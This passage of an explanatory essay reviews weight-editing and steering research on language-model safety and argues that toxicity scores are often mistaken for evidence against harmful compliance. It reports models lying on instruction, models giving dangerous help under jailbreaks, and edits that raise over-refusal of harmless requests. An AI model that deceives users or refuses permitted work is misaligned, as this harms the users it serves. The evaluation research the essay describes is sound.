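Task vectors are another recipe that researchers have moved from toxic language to harmful compliance. The method starts by making a model worse. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which introduced it, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then subtracted the original weights θ from the new ones to get the task vector τ, and moved the original model in the opposite direction:

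τ = θ_toxic − θ_original

θ_edited = θ_original − λτ

λ sets the strength of the edit. If a weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.53 after the toxic fine-tuning, an edit with λ = 1 sets it to 0.47. The edit reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed within half a point of the original. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on comments with low toxicity scores did worse on both measures. Training the model directly to make toxic comments less probable reduced toxicity but ruined its ordinary English.

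A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, which can include much more than toxicity. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity in Llama 2 7B without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. It therefore compared the toxic vector with seven others, from models fine-tuned on material such as physics books, Roman novels and instructions, and removed what the vectors had in common. Subtracting only the remaining component, which was specific to toxicity, reduced toxicity while preserving the other abilities. This resembles the step in ProFS that protects common words. So even for toxic language, a method that worked on GPT-2 needed an extra step to work on a larger model.

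Subtraction suits offensive wording because almost any other word is an acceptable replacement, so the editor doesn't have to choose one. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so lowering some raises the rest. Suppose that after "You are such a piece of", an insult has a probability of 30%, "work" has 20%, and all other words share 50%. If an edit removes the insult, "work" rises to about 29% and the others to about 71% combined.

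Subtraction is less reliable for dangerous requests because the result depends on which other replies the model was likely to give. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, treating whole replies as the options. In each case, the edit removes all the usable answers and leaves the relative likelihood of the other replies unchanged.

| Reply to a dangerous request | Base model: before | Base model: after | Chat model under a jailbreak: before | Chat model under a jailbreak: after |
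|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Refusal | 1% | 2% | 50% | 83% |
| Something else, such as a wrong answer or a list of further questions | 59% | 98% | 10% | 17% |

Both edited models have stopped giving dangerous help, but only the chat model has started to refuse reliably. The base model mostly gives wrong answers or changes the subject, and a wrong answer about explosives can injure the person who follows it. The example is simplified, but it is consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that deleting harmful-answer weights increased refusals only in models with safety training. Refusing is a separate behavior from not giving dangerous help, so an edit must add refusals or preserve those that training has already installed.

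*Safety Arithmetic* (2024) applies both ideas to harmful compliance. Its first stage is close to negating a task vector, but it fine-tunes on harmful questions with harmful answers instead of abusive comments. Subtracting the resulting direction from the weights makes such answers less likely. The second stage steers the model's activations towards safe responses, using examples of questions with safe answers. The method starts from chat models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, which already refuse many requests, and from models that others have fine-tuned for tasks such as mathematics.

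Researchers can also add refusal directly to the weights. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned one copy of a chat model to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and another to begin them with agreement. They then added the difference between the copies to the original weights:

θ_edited = θ_original + α(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

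The method first finds the parts of the network that most influence refusal, then fine-tunes only those parts, usually less than 5% of the parameters. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the edit against toxic comments, but the data and the sign are different, and a developer would have to build and test the two edits separately.

### Edits against sexism and lying on request

Researchers can build an edit against compliance with one kind of request and test it on another kind. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one edit against following instructions to give sexist answers and another against following instructions to lie. Their main tests used chat models from five families with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and they also tested the lying edit on models with up to 32 billion.

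Each edit needs only 25 questions and no training. For the sexism edit, the researchers asked each question once with an instruction to answer in a sexist way and once with an instruction to answer fairly. They then measured how active each input to a weight matrix was in the two cases. For input *j*, let *n*ⱼ(unwanted) and *n*ⱼ(wanted) be its average activity under the two instructions:

contrast *c*ⱼ = *v* × *n*ⱼ(unwanted) − (1 − *v*) × *n*ⱼ(wanted)

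score of weight *W*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × *c*ⱼ

The constant *v* controls how selective the method is. In the standard lying edit it is 0.27, so the contrast is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active under the instruction to lie. The edit weakens, deletes or reverses the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix.

On 116 new requests for sexist content, the sexism edit cut the average share of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. A standing instruction to answer fairly reduced it to 30.2% without any edit, and the two together reduced it to 11.9%. The lying edit raised the average share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9% on LIARS' BENCH, a test that instructs models to deceive the user. Results varied widely between models. After the sexism edit, Llama 3.1 8B still gave sexist answers to 32.8% of the requests, compared with 3.4% for Phi-4-mini.

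The researchers then tested Llama's sexism edit on lying, though they had built it without any lying prompts. The share of honest answers roughly doubled to 74.7% on LIARS' BENCH and rose from 27.8% to 76.3% on another lying test. Llama's edit for lying scored about 16 and 13 points higher, respectively. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that part of what the sexism edit removes is a shared mechanism for following instructions to produce content that the model would not otherwise produce.

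This is the best evidence in this area that an edit aimed at offensive content can change a different kind of compliance, but it doesn't show that the edit would stop dangerous help. The edited models mostly ignore the instruction to be sexist or to lie and answer the underlying question on its merits, rather than refusing. That works well for a question about women in engineering, but a request for help breaking into a company's network has no harmless question underneath. A model that answered it on its merits would give the help that the developer wants to prevent.

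The lying edit also hardly changed the model's behaviour in tests that pressured it by giving honesty bad consequences, without telling it to lie. By analogy, an edit against sexism on request might do little about sexist remarks that a model makes without being asked, which are closer to what RealToxicityPrompts measures.

Both edits have side effects. The sexism edit reduced MMLU scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points and made some models worse at following harmless style instructions, such as talking like a pirate. Llama followed 79.2% of these instructions after the edit, down from 95.8%, though the test had only 24 of them. The lying edit reduced scores on an instruction-following test by 6.2 points on average. In four models, it also cut compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, as in fiction or role-play, by 8 to 29 points. The models usually corrected the false statement instead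 of refusing the task. An edit that makes models less likely to follow unwanted instructions seems to make them less likely to follow some harmless ones too, which fits the idea of shared machinery.

### Refusal one category at a time

Kasliwal and colleagues built a separate refusal edit for each of five categories in six chat models. The health and legal categories consist largely of requests for professional advice, which most developers would treat more leniently than requests for help with crime. These are averages over the six models:

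| Category | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 35.2% | 83.5% | 3.7% |
| Hate | 56.8% | 82.6% | 1.8% |
| Sexual content | 8.7% | 62.9% | 4.5% |
| Health | 12.0% | 49.4% | 5.7% |
| Legal | 3.3% | 33.1% | 5.3% |

The edited models refused hate and crime requests most often, but the refusal rate for hate was already the highest before editing and rose by the fewest points. The method clearly works in more than one category. Still, success on hate speech would have been a poor predictor of the result on legal advice, where the edited models answered two thirds of the requests they were meant to refuse.

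Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found a similar pattern using deletion. A row of a weight matrix produces one number of the matrix's output, and setting the row to zero silences that number. The researchers looked for rows that push a chat model towards words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", and away from words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately". They kept rows that did this more for harmful requests than for matched harmless ones, and penalised those that matter for ordinary text:

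score of row *i* = (push towards compliance on harmful requests − push on harmless requests) − λ × (importance for ordinary text)

The importance and the two pushes are ranks within each layer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring rows in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the result with deleting the same number of random rows in each layer.

| Category | Rows deleted | Harmful requests refused | Refused after random deletions |
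|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate requests and 2.4% of the legal ones. Deletion can therefore increase refusal in a chat model, presumably because safety training has already taught the model to refuse. The choice of rows matters, since deleting random rows made the model refuse hate requests less often than before.

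The medical edit badly damaged the model's other abilities, though its result otherwise looks almost as good as the hate result. Deleting 10% of the rows reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to zero and its MMLU score by about 45 points. Eswar and colleagues explain that the signal separating harmful from harmless requests is much weaker in the medical and legal categories, so the method has to delete more rows to have any effect. Safety training probably also taught the model less refusal in those categories, leaving less for the method to uncover.

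Even the hate and crime edits lowered GSM8K scores by 22 to 34 points. They rarely caused refusals of the matched harmless requests (8% at most), but on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share refused rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The refusal rates are the best of 36 settings for each category, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the edits work. Kasliwal and colleagues used a different method, but both groups work at Lexsi Labs and used the same collection of requests, so their agreement about which categories are easy is not fully independent.

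Neither set of results directly shows how a hate edit affects responses to crime requests, because the main tests evaluated each edit on its own category. The evidence for a link between categories comes mostly from which rows the method selects. In Qwen3 8B, 44.5% of the rows selected for either hate or crime were selected for both. Hate and crime each overlapped with medical and legal advice by at most 13%.

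This overlap is suggestive, but the rows an edit deletes are an unreliable guide to the mechanism it affects. When Eswar and colleagues chose rows for the same category using two different measures of influence, the two sets shared only 3% to 6% of their rows, yet both edits made the model refuse. Different deletions can therefore produce the same behaviour, and two edits with little overlap might still act on one mechanism. It would be more informative than comparing rows to test the hate edit on crime requests, and to test whether deleting weights for one kind of harm makes the model refuse another, as Orgad and colleagues' transfer results for harmful answers suggest it would. Eswar and colleagues predict that a single edit built from both hate and crime requests would work for both, but they have not yet tried it.

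## How does treating the two as one inflate safety claims?

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, explains that a test score is valid only for particular interpretations and uses. GPT-2's lower toxicity score after a ProFS edit is good evidence that the edited model writes fewer offensive continuations, but poor evidence that a chatbot with the same kind of edit would refuse to help a burglar. The word "safer" can describe either result, so a paper can demonstrate the first and leave readers believing the second.

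### A broad claim resting on a toxicity score

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes its aim as improving "the safety and controllability of text generation". The method steers models away from toxic continuations and is meant for pretrained models that only complete text. The quoted sentence also mentions toxic continuations, so a careful reader won't be misled. But the claim is easily shortened to "improves the safety of text generation", which would also cover answers about explosives.

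Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, give an example of what a toxicity score can miss. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary instructions from which earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety. Training of this kind tends to weaken refusals. They then sent the models 440 unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, counted how many each model fulfilled, and used Perspective API to score the answers to hate-speech requests. Llama fulfilled more unsafe requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers barely changed. A developer who tracked only toxicity would have missed most of the damage. (The two figures don't match perfectly, since the first covers all 440 requests and the second only those for hate speech.)

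The difference between toxic language and harmful compliance is even clearer in individual replies. When a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, the fine-tuned Llama made a bland remark about the economy. The judge counted this remark as fulfilling the request, though its toxicity score was 0.040. When another user asked for something cruel about Asian students, the same model refused and called the user xenophobic. That refusal scored 0.548, above the usual cut-off for toxic text.

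Even a claim limited to offensive wording can overstate the safety gain. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to what users experience.

### Scores with little room to change

Chat models rarely swear at people who ask ordinary questions. Suppose a chat model gives toxic replies to 2% of test prompts. An edit can lower that rate by at most two percentage points, and the model would be 98% non-toxic whether or not it also explained how to make a poison. A good toxicity score is therefore almost no evidence of whether such a model gives dangerous help.

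Attack success rates can leave much more room for improvement than toxicity scores. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests 26 models using both attack success rates and Perspective API toxicity scores. DeepMath-Zero, a model trained for mathematics, complied with between 53% and 94% of disguised harmful requests in each of five categories.

Some refusal tests, however, leave as little room to show improvement as toxicity scores do. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages scores from five datasets. Four of the datasets plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of these, the average pass rate across the leaderboard's models was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%. The three easy datasets might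 still distinguish weaker models, but they can't show much difference between current ones. An edited model that scores 94% on one of them might have scored the same before the edit.

### One average over different harms

An average over several kinds of harm can be nearly the same for two models with very different weaknesses. These are attack success rates from *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, in percent, with a simple average added:

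| Category | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Economic crime | 29.7 | 56.8 |
| Violence | 75.7 | 56.8 |
| Copyright | 85.7 | 60.0 |
| Self-harm | 20.6 | 61.8 |
| Sexual crime | 67.6 | 54.1 |
| Average | 55.9 | 57.9 |

Each category has only 34 to 37 prompts, so the per-category figures are rough. Still, Llama answered about three times as many self-harm requests as Qwen did, and a reader who saw only the averages would think the models were equally safe.

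Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain HarmBench scores. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its basic form, the probability that model *i* passes request *j* is:

*P* = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the AI system's ability to refuse, *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of the request, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the request separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers compared statistical models of this kind that gave each AI system one ability with others that gave it several. One version had separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

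Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and measured how well each version of their statistical model predicted them. The prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.322 for the best version with one ability and 0.258 with three. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. They suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what a model memorised in training, so HarmBench's average mixes memorisation with willingness to refuse.

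The analysis used 81 models, many from the same few developers, and doesn't establish exactly how many abilities there are. It also doesn't cover unrequested insults, because HarmBench consists of requests. But if one ability can't explain the responses to harmful requests, a single ability seems unlikely to explain both those responses and unrequested insults.

### An invented edit with a 35% gain

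In a hypothetical example, a developer averages a model's toxicity probability and its attack success rate into an "unsafety score". Edit A removes directions that promote offensive words, and Edit B stops the model from giving usable answers to dangerous requests.

| Measure | Original model | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Attack success rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
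| Unsafety score (average) | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Reported improvement | | 35% | 25% |

Edit A cuts toxicity by almost half but doesn't reduce dangerous help, and the model still answers 200 out of 1,000 dangerous requests. The developer can truthfully report that the unsafety score fell by 35%. Based on that score, the developer would choose edit A over an edit that stopped all 200 answers, because toxicity started higher and had further to fall.

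Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If toxicity has weight *w* and attack success has weight 1 − *w*, edit A changes the score by:

*w* × (0.32 − 0.60) + (1 − *w*) × (0.20 − 0.20) = −0.28*w*

This is an improvement for any *w* above zero. An edit that cut toxicity from 0.60 to 0.32 but raised the attack success rate from 0.20 to 0.30 would also improve the equal-weight average, from 0.40 to 0.31, even though the model would give dangerous help 50% more often.

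Yu and colleagues propose weighting each category by how often real users make such requests:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of messages that make the request

Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates of 95.1% for hate and 80.6% for violence look fairly close, but violent requests were more common in the WildChat conversations, at 0.79% of messages, compared with 0.14% for hate. Multiplying each category's frequency by its unrefused share gives about 7 unrefused hate requests per 100,000 messages and about 150 for violence. (The paper's table has a larger figure for violence, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) These estimates are more informative than refusal rates alone, but they don't account for severity. A request for help with a biological weapon could matter more than every request for an insult, even if such requests are extremely rare.

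### Refusing more of everything

A developer can always lower a model's attack success rate by making it refuse more. Fraser and colleagues note that a model refusing every request would be useless but score perfectly on any safety benchmark.

Chehbouni and colleagues measured this side effect by training three older base models with DPO on Anthropic's HH dataset. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of the data and another on the whole dataset, which adds the part about harm. They tested the models on XSTest, which contains both unsafe questions and safe ones that sound alarming. With the full data, GPT-2 Large refused 61.2% of the unsafe questions and 33.7% of the safe ones, both up from 0.1%. OPT 2.7B refused 62.5% of the unsafe questions and 26.0% of the safe ones.

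The refusals were also uneven across groups. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted the names of different groups into XSTest's questions about discrimination. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. The harm part of the HH data contains many slurs and racist prompts, so the model may have learned to associate the names of some groups with harm. When the researchers retrained the model without any prompts containing such names, refusals of safe questions fell to 23.2%, but refusals of unsafe questions also fell, to 49.2%. Mixing offensive and dangerous material in one training set can therefore create a new harm while the headline safety figure improves.

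Some of the apparent refusals were also failures to understand. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by phrase matching, which counts an apology for not understanding the question as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of GPT-2 Large after it had trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on helpful data. (The looping replies that Dong and colleagues call pseudo-detoxification raise safety scores in a similar way.)

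### Why researchers still use toxicity

Toxicity is convenient to study. A test needs only a sentence opening, about 20 tokens of output and a classifier, so researchers can run it thousands of times on a small computer. They also don't have to write or publish working instructions for crimes. Even a model as small as GPT-2 produces toxic text.

Much of this work aims to explain how training and editing change a model, and it doesn't need toxicity to represent all of safety. Yang and colleagues, for example, discovered that DPO spreads its effect over many neurons. Uppaal and colleagues state the scope of their work in the subtitle of the ProFS paper, "A Case Study on Toxicity". Such a case study can show that a method works on one behaviour, which is a reason to try it on others, but it can't show that the method works on those too.

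Reducing abuse is also worthwhile in itself. After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, its hate-speech answers had an average toxicity of only about 0.3, but some scored far higher, including a detailed death threat at 0.911. A company whose customers use its chatbot has good reason to prevent such text, even if the same edit doesn't stop the model from helping with cybercrime.

### Can "toxicity" include dangerous help?

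Some researchers define toxicity broadly enough to include dangerous content. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a language model to grade replies for toxicity from 1 to 5. The definition covers disrespectful, hateful, biased and sexual content, and the top grade includes "dangerous/threatening language". The cash machine request that Dong and colleagues use to illustrate detoxification also fits this broad usage.

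This usage is defensible. In ordinary English, "toxic" means poisonous, and instructions for making a poison fit that meaning better than a swear word does. Developers also want to prevent both kinds of output and need one name for them.

A broad definition, however, requires equally broad tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that a benchmark can give consistent scores and still cover only part of what it claims to measure. RealToxicityPrompts is a reasonable test of toxicity in the narrow sense but covers only a small part of the broad sense. The five-point scale is also ambiguous. Its lowest grade is for a reply that is completely respectful, professional and appropriate. A courteous guide to breaking into a network is respectful and professional but not appropriate, and the grader has to decide whether polite instructions count as "dangerous language".

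Chehbouni and colleagues object to grouping together private data leaks, help with crime and hatred of a religious group, because these harms have different causes and need different remedies. Their objection is strongest when a single dataset or score has to cover all of them. A broad definition of toxicity is defensible as a heading over several separate results, but combining those results into a single score is defensible only if they rise and fall together. Researchers could check this with the kind of analysis that Stewart and colleagues ran on HarmBench.

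### What a sound report would contain

The most important requirement is to measure both behaviours on the same edited model, whichever one the edit targets, and to report them separately. *SGM* (2025), which describes a way to adjust neurons in models that handle both images and text, comes fairly close. It reports the share of harmful responses, a Perspective API toxicity score and a measure of general ability, and its test requests do not overlap with the data used to build the method.

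Test prompts should vary tone and danger independently. For example, a researcher could write polite and insulting versions of a request for a bread recipe, do the same for a request to break into a company's network, and repeat this across many topics. The researcher would then score each reply separately for offensive wording and for usable dangerous help. If the edited model refuses the insulting recipe request but helps with the polite break-in request, the edit has made it sensitive to tone and not to danger. This failure would not show up in a test set where every dangerous request is also rude.

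A sound report also counts broken or repetitive text as a failure, as Dong and colleagues recommend, and includes harmless requests that sound alarming. It repeats the measurements, because chance can have a large effect. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same data with different random seeds, and the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled after four passes ranged from 73% to 82%. A nine-point difference between an edited model and the model it is compared with might be due to chance. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, an earlier review of 445 benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

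### Testing for side effects

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, provide a framework for testing activation steering that would suit weight edits equally well. They first measure efficacy, meaning whether the intervention changes the target behaviour. They then measure specificity, meaning whether it leaves everything else alone, in three parts. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity covers behaviours closely related to the target, and robust specificity covers those same related behaviours under unfamiliar conditions such as jailbreaks. For any measure *m*, they compare the steered model *M*′ with the original *M*:

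Δ = *m*(*M*′) − *m*(*M*)

They applied this to steering that reduces over-refusal. The target was answering harmless questions that sound harmful, and the related behaviour was refusing requests that really are harmful. They tested five steering methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One method, partial orthogonalisation, tries to protect proper refusals by removing from its steering vector anything that lies along the direction for them. These are its results before and after steering, in percent:

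| Measure | What it tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions from PHTest answered | Efficacy | 84 → 93 | 84 → 91 |
| Harmless questions from OR-Bench-Hard answered | Efficacy on new data | 43 → 100 | 52 → 87 |
| MMLU | General specificity | 55 → 54 | 62 → 60 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | Control specificity | 97 → 94 | 88 → 93 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak | Robust specificity | 55 → 30 | 60 → 48 |

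If a report included only the first four rows, the results would look like a clear success, and Qwen would even seem safer than before. With jailbreaks added, both models became considerably less safe. Goyal and Daumé found this drop in safety with all five methods in all four models. None of the 12 earlier steering papers they reviewed had tested for it.

Goyal and Daumé argue that a jailbreak leads the model to represent a harmful request as harmless. In Qwen, the activations for jailbroken requests lay much closer to those for harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more likely to answer apparently harmless questions therefore also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. Building the steering vector with jailbreak examples might help, but they warn that this may not protect against new attacks.

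Applied to the two targets of safety editing, the framework would require different tests:

| | Edit against toxic language | Edit against harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Fewer offensive continuations, including implicit hate | Fewer usable answers to dangerous requests, including under attacks not used to build the edit |
| General specificity | Fluent text and unchanged scores on knowledge and reasoning | The same |
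| Control specificity | Dangerous requests refused as often as before | Alarming but harmless requests still answered, and no more insults than before |
| Robust specificity | Refusals that also hold under jailbreaks | The same harmless requests still answered when reworded or translated |

The claim should then match the tests. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers name the harms they measure, list those they leave out, and report results as observed frequencies, not probabilities. Only 34% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed state which risks they don't cover. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of misleading claims about AI capabilities, likewise treats disciplined reporting as the way to keep claims in line with evidence.

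A suitable claim for the ProFS result on GPT-2 would be "the edit reduced offensive wording in sentence continuations by 44%, and we did not test dangerous requests". For DINM, it would be "the edited model gave safe replies to more jailbreak prompts, some of those replies were repetitive, and we did not test unrequested insults". Both are longer than "the edit made the model safer", but they could help a developer decide what to test next.
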